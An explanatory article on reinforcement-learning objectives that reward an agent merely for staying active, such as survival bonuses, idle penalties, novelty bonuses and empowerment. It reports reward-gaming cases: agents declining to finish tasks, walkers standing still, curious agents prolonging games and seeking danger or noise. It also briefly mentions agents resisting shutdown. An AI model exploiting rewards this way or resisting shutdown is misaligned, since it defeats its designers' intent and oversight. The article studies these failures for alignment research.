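# Goals that exist only to keep an agent active, and their side effects for AI alignment

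## What it means for a goal to exist only to keep an agent active

An activity-maintaining objective rewards an artificial agent for acting, for being able to act, or for varying its actions, rather than for any particular outcome. Examples include bonuses for visiting unfamiliar places or acting unpredictably, a fixed reward for every moment the agent stays running, and a reward for empowerment, a measure of how much an agent's actions could affect what it later observes. Engineers mostly add such objectives because an agent that never tries anything learns nothing. These objectives matter for AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what their designers intend, because an agent that always has a reason to stay active may also have a reason to gather resources, resist being switched off, or keep busy after its work is done.

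### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Most work on these objectives comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical score. The program is the agent, and everything it interacts with is its environment. At each time step the agent observes the state of the environment, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. A policy is the rule that links states to actions. The aim, as Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2019) state it in *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, is to find the policy with the highest expected discounted return. This is the sum of all future rewards, in which each step of delay shrinks a reward by a discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1:

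G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a reward of 1 counts in full at the next step, as 0.9 one step later, and as 0.81 the step after that. A reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. With γ = 0.99, the same rewards add up to 100, so the discount factor determines how much the distant future counts.

An episode is one run from start to finish, such as a game of chess or an attempt at a maze. To use the same formula for return when episodes end, theorists treat the end as an absorbing state, which the agent cannot leave and which yields zero reward from then on. Death and being switched off fit the same description. A robot that receives a reward of 1 per step, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9, and falls over permanently after three steps has a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71, compared with 10 if it never falls.

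An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps with something else. For most people, money is instrumental. Staying active is instrumental to a great many goals. For example, a robot sent for coffee has to keep running until it has delivered the coffee. An activity-maintaining objective makes staying active a final goal, when it is usually only instrumental.

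### Entropy and mutual information

Several of these objectives use two quantities from information theory. The first, entropy, measures how uncertain a result is. It is measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. For results with probabilities p, the entropy H is −Σ p log₂ p. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. A toss of a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, and a toss of a two-headed coin has none. A roll of a fair six-sided die has log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits.

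Mutual information measures how much one result reveals about another. Aubret and colleagues write it as I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X) is the uncertainty about X and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once Y is known. Suppose somebody rolls a fair die out of sight and reports only whether the number is even. The report cuts the possible numbers from six to three, and the uncertainty from log₂ 6 (about 2.58 bits) to log₂ 3 (about 1.58 bits), so it carries exactly 1 bit of information about the die. If the person instead tosses a fair coin and reports how it landed, the report is equally unpredictable but carries no information about the die.

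The same measure applies when an agent's action replaces the die and its next observation replaces the report. If a machine has six buttons and each opens a different door, its choice of button can convey 2.58 bits through what it sees next. If three buttons open the left door and three open the right, the figure drops to 1 bit. If doors open at random whatever the machine presses, the figure is zero, even though what it sees varies just as much. In *Empowerment*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) defined empowerment as the largest value this quantity can take over all ways of choosing the actions.

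### A test for activity-maintaining objectives

The test for whether an objective belongs to this class is whether it still gives a higher reward when the agent acts more, can act longer or varies its actions more, with every outcome in the world held fixed. "Outcome" here covers anything a designer might care about apart from the agent's own activity, including when it happens. Five cases show how the test works and where it is hard to apply.

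A chess program that receives 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw gets the same total for winning in 20 moves as for winning in 60, so its objective is not activity-maintaining. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the 20-move win counts for about 0.83 and the 60-move win for about 0.55, and a program in a lost position does better by prolonging the game. But these totals differ only because the result comes at a different time, and the test holds timing fixed too, so the objective is still not activity-maintaining.

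A thermostat fails the test even more plainly, because if sunshine keeps the room at 20 degrees, it can leave the boiler off all day at no loss. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, contrasts this kind of equilibrium-seeking with maximising. A search for one particular website stops when the site turns up, but a search for the best-tasting wine must in principle continue until the searcher has sampled every wine. Barto thinks this "incessant" quality is a strength of reinforcement learning. It also means that busy behaviour is weak evidence of an activity-maintaining objective. The wine-taster is rewarded only for finding the best wine, not for tasting, and keeps going because a better one may remain.

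A reward of one point for every second a robot stays upright passes the test for a goal that exists only to keep an agent active, because the robot collects 100 points in a hundred seconds whether or not it carries anything anywhere. But if the designer wanted a mast for a camera, standing is the desired outcome, and the same formula is an ordinary task reward. We can therefore apply the test only after listing the outcomes the designer wants, and I see no formula that would supply that list. The robot's behaviour doesn't settle the question either, because a robot that receives −1 when it falls and 0 at all other times, with discounting, also does best by staying up as long as it can.

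A curious maze-runner gets a bonus for entering unfamiliar passages. If two runners leave by the same exit at the same minute, the one that looked into more side passages has earned more, so this objective also counts as one that exists only to keep an agent active. The runner collects its bonus even if nobody ever uses what it learned, although one could object that the knowledge is itself an outcome. Baldassarre (2019), in *Intrinsic Motivations and Open-ended Learning*, comes close to saying so when he defines such motivations by their function, which is to drive agents to acquire knowledge and skills that become useful later. He also points out that some bonuses depend only on how often each state has come up, not on whether the agent has learned anything. He notes that hunger comes back after a meal, while curiosity about a given thing tends to go away for good once the agent has learned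 it. The runner's bonus therefore runs out in a small and predictable maze.

The last case is a machine whose reward increases with the number of options it has. If it stands in a hall with five unlocked doors, it can score higher than a machine that has just used the only door in its room, without walking through any of them or changing anything around it. Klyubin and colleagues developed their measure from similar examples. Othello players improved when they learned to value mobility, the number of moves open to them. Money and social rank likewise give a person or a chimpanzee more options.

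Most objectives that pass the test are intrinsic rewards, which the agent computes from its own experience, predictions or options. According to *Human Perception of Intrinsically Motivated Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction* (2020), formal models of intrinsic motivation are all free of semantics, independent of any task, universal, and computable from the agent's own perspective. Such rewards tend to pass because a formula without access to meanings cannot favour a cured patient over a sick one. The two classes do not fully overlap, however. The upright robot's points come from its designer, while hunger arises inside the animal but aims at food. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022) notes more generally that a motivation can have an internal source and an extrinsic reason.

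Barto goes further and doubts that a clean line separates intrinsic from extrinsic reward. He argues that exploration and play also help animals survive, though less directly and less certainly than eating does, so he prefers a continuum. That seems right as an explanation of why animals have the rewards they do. But the test depends only on what an objective rewards, regardless of why it evolved or why an engineer added it.

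### Four senses of "active"

"Active" can mean at least four things: still running, not idle, varied in behaviour, or able to do many things. An objective can reward one of these without rewarding the others. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) distinguishes empowerment, which it presents as an "orthogonal" view, from motivations that depend on an agent's past path. *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) adds that empowerment does not account for the agent's uncertainty or how often it has visited a state. An agent with many working tools in a room it knows well scores high on empowerment and low on novelty.

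| Objective | Sense of "active" that it pays for | A high-scoring agent that looks inactive in another sense |
|---|---|---|
| Per-step reward (a fixed amount for each step survived) | Still running | Stands motionless for ever |
| Penalty for the idle action (doing nothing for one step) | Not idle | Presses the same useless button at every step |
| Novelty bonus | Varied in the situations it reaches | Tours many new rooms and ends in one it cannot leave |
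| Entropy bonus | Varied in its actions, or in the states that follow | Picks at random among buttons that do nothing |
| Empowerment | Able to do many things | Waits at a crossroads and takes none of the roads |

Researchers usually classify these goals by what their formulas compute. In *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026) divide 24 intrinsic objectives into three families. Curiosity objectives use an agent's predictions, entropy objectives use the spread of states it has visited, and competency objectives use the link between its choices and their results. They warn that some algorithms mix the families. For questions about side effects, it is more useful to classify goals by what "active" means, because a machine that tries to stay switched on poses different problems from one that keeps moving.

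### Where the idea came from

Psychologists faced this question before computer scientists did. In the 1940s, Clark Hull's influential theory traced all motivation to bodily needs such as hunger and thirst. Barto recounts evidence that did not fit the theory. Monkeys worked for hours at mechanical puzzles without expecting food, and rats crossed electrified grids to explore new spaces. Animals would also learn a task to get access to a running wheel, which suggested an "activity drive". The psychologist Robert White objected in 1959 that adding drives of this kind would make the concept of a drive meaningless. No bodily tissue lacks anything when an animal is not exploring, and no bodily state satisfies the urge to explore the way a full stomach satisfies hunger.

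Jürgen Schmidhuber's curiosity algorithm contained a world model, a component that learns to predict what the environment will do next, and rewarded the controller whenever the prediction was wrong. As the model improved, the reward shrank, and the controller moved on to something the model could not yet predict. *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) identifies a flaw in this scheme. Where events are truly random, the predictions never improve, so the reward never stops. The paper proposes rewarding improvement in the predictions instead, and adding that bonus to whatever reward the task supplies. Many later systems also combine a task reward with a bonus, and the test then picks out the bonus.

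In 2005, Klyubin and colleagues proposed empowerment as a general substitute for utility functions that engineers had to design separately for each system. Researchers introduced entropy into reinforcement learning to keep policies from settling too early on mediocre behaviour. In *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan (2022) classifies maximising action entropy as a classical exploration strategy, separately from intrinsic rewards.

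### A bonus during training and a goal of the trained agent

An agent trained with an objective that keeps it active need not have such an objective after training. In the simplest case, engineers remove the intrinsic reward. Baldassarre describes a robotics competition in which a simulated arm first handled objects with no goal or reward from its designers, and then had to recreate specific arrangements of them. Keller and colleagues separate the intrinsic reward from the task more strictly by giving each agent two controllers. One learns from the intrinsic reward and gathers experience, and the other learns from the task reward. The intrinsic reward affects the world model only through the experience gathered. In one set of tests, they kept the world model and the stored experience but trained a new task controller on the task reward.

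Using novelty bonuses to learn a world model can work well, and the controller that does the task gets no reward for novelty. On 25 simulated body-control tasks, after a million steps of exploration, many of the bonuses produced world models good enough for the controller to match agents trained on the task itself. In Craftax, a game of gathering and crafting, the best combination reached 51% of the performance of agents trained on the task.

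At the other extreme, a program may compute the bonus while it runs and pick whichever action scores highest, so calling the bonus its goal is fairly literal. In the original empowerment experiments, Klyubin and colleagues used an evolutionary algorithm to search for good sensor layouts, with empowerment as the measure of fitness. These experiments fit neither case, because they used empowerment to select the agent's body, not its moves.

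The hard case in between is a policy that learns under a bonus and then runs by itself. A reward shapes a policy but need not become its aim. In the simplest algorithms, as Barto explains, a good result strengthens the tendency to repeat the action that came before it. This process doesn't require the finished policy to represent reward at all. Evolution is the best-known parallel. Barto takes up a question from the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels, who asked why people care about anything besides having successful descendants if that is all evolution selects for. Drawing on simulations by Satinder Singh and colleagues, he answers that creatures who also find food, play and exploration rewarding can end up fitter than creatures rewarded only for the bare essentials of survival and reproduction.

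Suppose a maze-runner trains with a novelty bonus in mazes where every door leads somewhere new. It might learn to keep track of where it has been and seek out places it hasn't visited, or it might learn to go through any door it sees. Both policies earn the same bonus in training, so nobody could distinguish them from the training scores alone. But in a building whose doors lead round in a circle, a runner with the first policy stops circling once it has seen every room, while a runner with the second keeps going for as long as it has power.

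## Pay for every step survived and penalties for standing idle

The simplest objective for keeping an agent active is a fixed reward, c, at every step. With a discount factor of γ, an endless run of these rewards is worth c/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99 that is 100 times c, so a per-step reward that looks negligible can outweigh the reward for the task itself.

Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 receives 0.1 per step and can at any moment finish its task for a reward of 5, which ends the episode. Continuing forever is worth 0.1/0.01 = 10, so the best policy is never to finish. Even waiting one step and then finishing yields 0.1 + 0.99 × 5 = 5.05, which is more than finishing now, and the same is true at every later step. If the per-step reward is −0.1 instead, continuing forever is worth −10, so an agent with no better option is better off taking an exit worth −5.

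In general, an agent whose only other source of reward is c per step passes up a finish worth F whenever c/(1 − γ) is greater than F. The choice therefore depends on the discount factor γ as well as the reward per step. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 0.1 per step is worth only 1 in total, so the agent takes the finish worth 5.

### When the constant makes no difference

If no action can end the episode, adding a constant reward c to every step gives every policy the same extra return, c/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. The best policy therefore stays the best. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, includes the proof as an exercise. The next exercise is to work out whether the result also holds for a task with episodes, such as running a maze.

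Adding a constant c to the reward at every step can change the best policy when episodes can end, because the total added depends on how long the agent's actions make the episode last. Over T steps, the constant adds c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ) to the discounted return. With c = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, that is about 0.96 for a 10-step episode and about 6.34 for a 100-step episode. Some other bonuses leave the best policy unchanged even when episodes can end. A constant would do so only if all episodes had the same length, or if the agent kept receiving c in the absorbing state after the end, where the reward is zero by convention. A positive per-step reward therefore makes continuing better than having stopped, and a negative one makes it worse.

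Designers often want to penalize each step rather than reward it. Sutton and Barto describe a maze robot that receives 1 for escaping and 0 at all other times, without discounting. The robot shows no improvement because an escape after 10,000 steps scores the same as an escape after ten. The usual remedy is a reward of −1 per step, which gives faster escapes a higher score and is the opposite of an objective that keeps an agent active.

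### A gridworld where the reward per step decides the policy

*Making Complex Decisions*, a chapter of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's artificial intelligence textbook, shows how much can depend on the reward per step. An agent starts in the bottom left corner of a grid four squares wide and three high, with one square walled off. The top right square is an exit worth 1, and the square just below it is an exit worth −1. A move goes in the intended direction 80% of the time and slips to each side 10% of the time. An agent that hits a wall stays where it is. Future rewards are not discounted, and only the reward per step varies.

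| Reward per step | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Below about −1.6 | Head for the nearest exit, even if it is the one worth −1 |
| About −0.43 to −0.085 | Take the shortest route to the good exit and risk slipping into the bad one |
| −0.04 | Take a longer route where the shortcut passes the bad exit |
| About −0.02 to 0 | Take no risk at all of the bad exit, even at the cost of bumping into walls |
| Above 0 | Stay away from both exits forever |

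Six other policies are best for other values. The extremes are easiest to understand from the square beside the bad exit, where the agent can leave by the bad exit in one move or by the good exit in two. The good exit gives 2 more points but takes one more move, so if moves never slipped, the two choices would be equal at exactly −2 per step. Slips shift that point to about −1.6. In the policy that *Markov Decision Processes*, by Chen, Gao and Vanberlo, shows for lower values, the agent steps straight into the bad exit from this square.

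At −0.01 per step, the best action from the same square is to push against the walled-off square on the other side. The agent stays put 80% of the time and otherwise slips safely up or down. Getting away takes five tries on average, for an average total penalty of 0.05, whereas walking straight up carries a 10% risk of the bad exit on the first try. An observer might think the agent is broken. Gao (2021) summarizes the pattern in *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1*: "the better the conditions, the more conservative the policy".

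When the reward per step is above zero, most squares have no single best action. Pacing, circling and pushing against a wall all earn the same, provided the agent cannot slip into an exit. The total reward is infinite only because there is no discount factor. With γ = 0.99, the agent would refuse the good exit only if each step earned more than 0.01.

### Survival bias in imitation learning

Designers can also create a per-step reward by accident. In adversarial imitation learning, an agent learns from recordings of an expert and receives no task reward. A second network, the discriminator, estimates the probability D that a step came from the expert, and the agent gets a higher reward for steps with a high D. Two common formulas for this reward are −log(1 − D), which is never negative, and log D, which is never positive. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*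 that the first formula acts as a survival bonus and the second as a penalty on every step, regardless of what the expert was doing, because the agent gets zero reward after an episode ends.

Their example has two ordinary states and a goal. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. A slower agent goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and then to the goal. A fully trained discriminator gives a reward of about 0.30 for each step from 1 to 2, about 0.48 for the step to the goal and nothing for the step back, which the expert never takes. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the detour earns about 1.06 and the expert's route about 0.77, even though the discriminator correctly classifies the step back as non-expert.

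Kostrikov and colleagues also trained Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with a discriminator that had learned nothing and output 0.5 at every step, so the robot received a constant positive reward and saw no demonstrations. It still scored around 1,000, about a third of the expert's score, and beat an agent trained to copy the expert's actions directly. Hopper's scoring includes a survival bonus, so a robot can earn much of that score by not falling over. An imitation method can therefore look good on such a task without imitating anything, which is a problem with the benchmark as well as the reward.

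The same positive formula did not recover the expert's behaviour at all on tasks that called for speed, even with 600 human demonstrations. In these tasks, a simulated arm had to reach a block, or push one block next to another, in as few frames as possible. A third formula can give rewards of either sign. Early in training, the discriminator easily distinguishes the agent from the expert, so most of these rewards are negative, and agents commonly learn to end the episode early instead of imitating the expert.

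Kostrikov and colleagues proposed adding the absorbing state to the recordings as a state of its own, so that the discriminator learns a reward for it, as for any other state, instead of the reward being fixed at zero. If the expert's episodes end in success, reaching the end becomes valuable. The arm learned quickly with this change.

*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls the two problems survival bias and termination bias, and argues that the remedy doesn't handle tasks with several kinds of ending, only some of which count as success. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) adds that the method turns a finite task into an endless one and needs extra code around each environment. *DERAIL* (2020) provides a pair of tasks for detecting the bias. In both, the agent can either alternate between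 two states until time runs out or end the episode early, but the reward per step is 1 in the first task and −1 in the second. An algorithm biased towards survival does well on the first and badly on the second, so someone who tested it only on the first would mistake the bias for skill.

### Walkers that stand still

Most documented cases of survival bonuses going wrong come from simulated walking. In *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (2018), the bonus led to policies that made the bodies stand still for a thousand steps. *ClipUp* (2020) reports the same problem, as does *Multitask Neuroevolution for Reinforcement Learning with Long and Short Episodes* (2022), where a simulated humanoid stood in place until the episode ended. All three projects dealt with the problem by removing the bonus during training.

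The humanoid's bonus was 5 points per step, so standing still for 1,000 steps earned 5,000. Suppose that walking forward adds 1 point per step. A perfect walker would then earn 6,000, but a beginner who falls after 100 steps would earn 600. Walking is the best policy, yet almost every early attempt at it earns thousands of points less than standing still. Without the bonus, the beginner would earn 100 and an agent standing still would earn nothing. The bonus thus probably makes standing still a local optimum, a policy better than similar ones but not the best overall. The gridworld agent that refuses to leave is different because refusing is its best policy overall.

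Removing the bonus can also hurt performance. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) compared bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 on a simulated walker and left the bonus out when scoring the results. A bonus of 1 clearly did best. With 0, the agent had too much trouble finding a basic gait, and with 5, it exploited the bonus and neglected the other parts of the reward. The results may differ from those of the three projects that dropped the bonus because of the choice of algorithm. Those projects used random search or evolutionary methods, which judge a whole policy by its total score, while *Learning to Locomote* used a method that learns from individual steps.

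Survival bonuses are still used. *HuMBLE* (2026) gives its robots a constant reward at each step, partly to discourage early endings and partly to keep the total reward positive. A positive total matters because walking robots often also lose points for things like jerky movement. If the losses outweigh the gains, a robot can score higher by falling over early.

A wrongly set threshold can have the same effect. *PhySA* (2026) describes a bonus that a simulated humanoid earned while its height was at least 1.1 metres. The researchers used the same threshold for a smaller robot, the Unitree G1, which measures 0.79 metres when standing. The G1 could never earn the bonus and lost 10 points at every step. With a corrected threshold, it earned the bonus 94.1% of the time. The smoother movement the project was testing for still did not appear, so the threshold was at most part of the problem.

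Caution can also appear without an explicit survival bonus if the consequences of falling are severe enough. The robots in *Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026) had to follow a commanded speed and avoid falls that would end the episode. On stepping stones and balance beams, policies trained from scratch tended to stop in front of the obstacle. The designers added a bonus for keeping forward speed within a loose range around the command, which rewards progress in a chosen direction rather than movement in general.

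An agent rewarded for surviving does not necessarily stand still. *Two-Timescale Learning Using Idiotypic Behaviour Mediation For A Navigating Mobile Robot* (2010) warns that robots rewarded for meeting no obstacles might circle on the spot and collect reward forever, but it gives this as a reason for a design choice, not as a measured result. But rewarding survival does not encourage an agent to go anywhere new. In *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022), a reward-maximising agent on average left part of a four-room arena unvisited, unlike an agent that sought variety.

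### Penalties on the idle action

A penalty for standing idle makes an agent move. It lowers the reward for idling and leaves the rewards for all other actions unchanged, so an agent with nothing else to gain switches to the easiest alternative. If a robot loses 0.1 for each idle step and nothing for moving, it can avoid every penalty by rocking back and forth between two squares. Carrying a box across the room avoids the same penalty but is harder to learn, so any preference for carrying the box has to come from the task reward.

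The clearest documented example comes from simulated warehouse robots, and no comparably documented case from video games has been found. *PRIMAL* (Sartoretti, Kerr and colleagues, 2018) trained robots to reach their goals on a shared grid without colliding. A robot lost 0.3 points for each move and 0.5 for standing still away from its goal, but nothing for resting on the goal. The team found that training went poorly without the extra penalty for standing still. During training they also stopped robots from stepping straight back to the square they had just left, because policies tended to settle into moving back and forth.

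Given these penalties, one would expect oscillation. A robot that has to wait four steps for a corridor to clear is penalized 2.0 for standing still but only 1.2 for moving back and forth. Sartoretti and colleagues don't attribute the oscillation to the penalty, though, and it may have had other causes. Their ban on stepping straight back also leaves a gap, since a robot can circle a block of four squares for the same 1.2 penalty. *ALPHA* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a later system that Sartoretti helped design, gave a penalty of 0.3 both for moving and for standing still away from the goal, so pacing no longer reduced the total penalty. It also changed much else, so its results can't show the effect of the new penalties alone.

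When robots can rest at their goals without penalty, they have no reason to keep moving after they arrive, but they may also block others. In a simpler version of the training, robots hurried to their goals and stayed there even when they were in the way, although moving aside would have ended the episode sooner and earned every robot more reward. Sartoretti and colleagues added a penalty of 2 for blocking.

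Penalising idling and rewarding movement can lead to different behaviour when an agent can end its task, as the c/(1 − γ) calculation shows. Compare a robot that loses 0.1 when idle and gets 0 when moving with one that gets 0 when idle and 0.1 when moving. The second robot's reward is always exactly 0.1 higher, so in a task that never ends, the two have the same best policy. If both can finish for a reward of 5, with γ = 0.99, their best policies differ. The robot with the idle penalty finishes at once, because moving forever would earn it nothing. The robot with the movement bonus never finishes, because it can earn 10 by moving forever. A penalty on idling therefore encourages an agent to stay active while it runs, without giving it a reason to keep running.

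### Stalling in software agents

Some agents stall because of penalties meant for something else. In *A Multiagent CyberBattleSim for RL Cyber Operation Agents* (2023), an agent in a simulated computer network lost a point for each invalid action. Many versions of its "connect" action were invalid, so it never chose that action and scored 0. An agent without the penalty scored 283, and one that received 0 for invalid actions scored 359. The penalty also applied to attempts the agent needed to make to learn.

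*RLVP* (2026) calls this kind of outcome the "inaction trap". When agents were trained on penalties with no reward for the result, every run ended with zero success. The paper recommends penalising specific wrong actions that a program can check, and never penalising a failure to act or a lack of progress. On this view, the reward for the outcome should keep an agent working, so an idle penalty has little use.

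Some newer evidence points mildly the other way. *My FAULT* (2026) trained language-model agents with penalties for steps diagnosed as faulty, including correctly formatted steps that did nothing. The share of these idle steps fell from 3.0% to 1.7%. When the same starting model was trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method without these penalties, the share rose from 2.6% to 3.8%. Each method was run only once, so the penalties may not have caused the difference. The drop also doesn't show that useful steps replaced the idle ones.

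One alternative is to penalise steps that show the agent nothing new. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) deducts points whenever an action returns an observation from earlier in the same episode. Pressing a dead button then loses as many points as doing nothing, which removes the easiest way to avoid an idle penalty. The argument for this approach depends on a failed action changing nothing and always returning the same message. An agent would also lose points for waiting for a slow page to load if the screen stayed the same, even when waiting was right.

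The computer-control agent in *Towards General Computer Control with Hierarchical Agents and Multi-Level Action Spaces* (2025) loses 0.05 points for each step, to encourage short solutions. On its own, that penalty would favour giving up, so the agent also loses points for stopping before the task is complete. It is penalised further if it makes no progress for more than three steps or repeats itself. The penalty for repetition is 3 points for the third identical action in a row, 9 for the fourth and 21 for the fifth.

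## Rewards for novelty

Designers can discourage repetition with a novelty bonus, which rewards an agent for reaching situations that it has rarely met or cannot yet predict. Unlike a fixed reward per step, the bonus usually shrinks as the agent gains experience, so the agent's incentive to keep moving may fade, depending on the formula and the agent's surroundings.

### Counting visits

The simplest novelty bonus is 1/√n, where n is the number of times the agent has visited the current state. The first visit to a state earns 1, the 100th earns 0.1 and the 10,000th earns 0.01.

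In a small world that never changes, restlessness fades because the visit count for every room keeps rising. An agent that divides its time evenly among 100 rooms earns a bonus of 0.1 per step after 10,000 steps and 0.01 per step after a million. At that point, with a discount factor of γ = 0.99, all its future bonuses are worth about 1, so it would accept a reward of 5 for finishing its task and stopping. In an open world, where the agent can enter a new room at every step, it earns 1 per step for as long as it runs. Its future bonuses are always worth 100, so it never accepts the reward of 5 for stopping.

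Some novelty rewards don't fade, even in a small world. *From Curiosity to Competence* defines novelty as the negative log of the current state's share of all visits so far. If an agent visits 100 rooms evenly, each room's share is 1/100 and the reward stays at about 4.6 (using natural logarithms), however long the agent runs. The reward approaches zero only if the agent settles in one place.

Counting also fails when an agent's observations are camera or screen images, because the agent rarely receives exactly the same image twice, so almost every count stays at 1. Most later bonuses therefore use prediction errors instead of counts.

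### Using prediction errors

In the usual version, a network f takes the current observation x and the action a, and predicts features of the next observation x′. These features, φ(x′), are a shorter list of numbers computed from the image. The bonus is the squared prediction error, ‖f(x, a) − φ(x′)‖², which tends to be large in unfamiliar places and small in familiar ones.

The choice of features matters a great deal. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, give the example of an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. Nobody can predict the position of every leaf, so an agent that predicts raw pixels stays curious about the leaves forever. To avoid this, they learned the features by training a network to work out, from two successive images, which action the agent had taken between them. The leaves don't help with that, so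 the training doesn't encourage the features to include them. With this bonus as its only reward, an agent got through a good part of the first level of Super Mario Bros.

*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards et al., 2018) replaces predicting the future with an artificial problem. A predictor network learns to copy the output of a target network, whose weights are random and never change, on the agent's observations. The bonus is the squared difference between their outputs, ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖². The target's output means nothing, but the predictor copies it well only for observations similar to those it has trained on. To check this, the team trained a predictor on images of handwritten zeros mixed with varying numbers of another digit. The more examples of the other digit it had trained on, the smaller its error on new examples of that digit.

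Learning progress, a reward Schmidhuber proposed in 1991, is the model's prediction error before it learns from an observation minus its error afterwards. It is zero for things the agent has already mastered and averages zero for things nobody could learn. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026), a position paper on language-model agents, lists what such a reward needs: a predictive model, updates to it while the agent acts, a reward for the improvement, and actions chosen in light of that reward. If engineers stop the updates, learning progress immediately falls to zero, whereas a bonus for prediction errors would continue at the level it had reached.

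### Games without a task reward

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents with prediction error as the only reward in 54 environments: 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., a two-player version of Pong, two simulated robot tasks and two mazes. The agents received no signal that an episode had ended.

The team removed the end-of-episode signal because it can reveal the task. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, a reward of 1 for every step alive is enough to get a high score. If death had cut off all future reward, the curiosity bonus would also have rewarded survival. Without the signal, the agent's return continued into the next game, so death was just another event, "to be avoided only if it is boring".

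The agents avoided dying anyway, because death sent them back to the start of the game, which they had seen many times and could predict. In Breakout, the pattern of remaining bricks gets more complicated as the game goes on, and losing the last life restores the familiar full wall.

How much a novelty reward discourages dying depends on the agent's surroundings. Suppose the latest part of a game gives a steady novelty reward of 0.5 per step, the opening gives 0.01 per step, and getting back takes 100 steps. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, staying in the latest part is worth 50 and starting again is worth about 19, so the agent loses about 31 by dying. It would lose nothing if the latest part became as familiar as the opening, and it would do better by dying if a restart led somewhere new.

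Curious agents scored more game points than an agent acting at random in 75% of the Atari games when they used Pathak's kind of features, and in 70% when they used random features. In some games, including Atlantis and IceHockey, a curious agent did worse than the random one. Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity did so well because people design games to guide players through a series of new experiences. If so, the high scores are partly due to how games are designed, and novelty may match the designer's aims much less well outside games.

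When curious agents controlled both paddles in Pong, the rallies grew so long that they broke the game emulator. OpenAI, where several of the researchers worked, reports that even against the game's built-in opponent, the agent tried to prolong the game rather than win. In Bowling, by contrast, a curious agent played better than agents trained directly on the score. OpenAI thinks the agent was drawn to the scoreboard, which flashes unpredictably after a strike.

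### Dancing with skulls

Random network distillation became known for its results on Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the player searches 24 rooms for keys and treasure while avoiding deadly obstacles. Agents rewarded only with its novelty bonus consistently found more than half of the rooms. Agents also rewarded for the game score averaged 8,152 points, compared with 4,753 for an average human and 2,497 for the same learning algorithm without the bonus.

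In a section titled "Dancing with skulls", Burda and colleagues report that once an agent had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often kept interacting with dangerous objects. It jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates, and got on and off disappearing bridges. In another game, Pitfall!, agents behaved similarly. The researchers suggest this may be because dangerous situations are hard to reach, and so are rarer in the agent's past experience than safe ones.

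The count bonus gives a rough idea of the size of this effect. If an agent has stood on a safe platform 10,000 times and been in mid-air above a skull 100 times, it receives ten times as large a bonus for the jump as for standing on the platform. The danger itself adds nothing to the bonus. In one recorded episode of Montezuma's Revenge, the distillation bonus also spiked when the agent lost a life or narrowly escaped an enemy.

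The way the team calculated returns also gave the agent less reason to avoid risks. The return from the game score stopped at game over, while the return from novelty carried on into the next game. An agent with no more points in reach therefore had little to lose except the time needed to get back. The researchers chose this deliberately, and give the example of a player called Alice who attempts a tricky manoeuvre to reach a suspected secret room. If game over reduced all her future reward to zero, she might be too cautious to try. In their tests without a game score, agents explored more rooms when their novelty return continued after game over than when it stopped there.

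Dancing with skulls should become less rewarding with practice, because near misses become familiar. But Burda and colleagues also divided the bonus by a running estimate of how much the novelty returns varied, to keep rewards on a consistent scale. When the bonus shrinks everywhere, this scaling can increase the bonus that remains. An engineer who wanted the agent's restlessness to fade would have to check the scaled bonus as well as the unscaled one.

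### The noisy-TV problem

A novelty bonus can also attract an agent to things that are neither useful nor dangerous. In the noisy-TV problem, the agent gets stuck at a source of endless random noise. *Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) uses a television whose screen shows 200 random black or white pixels, with a new pattern every time the agent looks.

Suppose an agent with a prediction-error bonus enters a building that contains this television. At first it predicts everything badly, so many things earn it a bonus. As it learns, its errors about walls and doors fall towards zero. Its errors about the screen stop falling once it guesses halfway between black and white for every pixel, which is the best possible guess. That guess is off by 0.5 on each of the 200 pixels, so the distance between the guess and the screen is √200 × 0.5, or about 7.07, at every step. Eventually nothing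 else in the building gives as large a bonus, and the agent learns to go to the television and stay there. It then gathers no data about the other rooms, so its knowledge of them stops improving.

Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, prove a formula that separates the useful part of a reward for surprise from the rest. They measure surprise as −log p, where p is the probability the agent gave to what it then saw. For an ideal predictor, the expected surprise equals the information the agent gains about how its world works plus the entropy that would remain even if it knew this completely.

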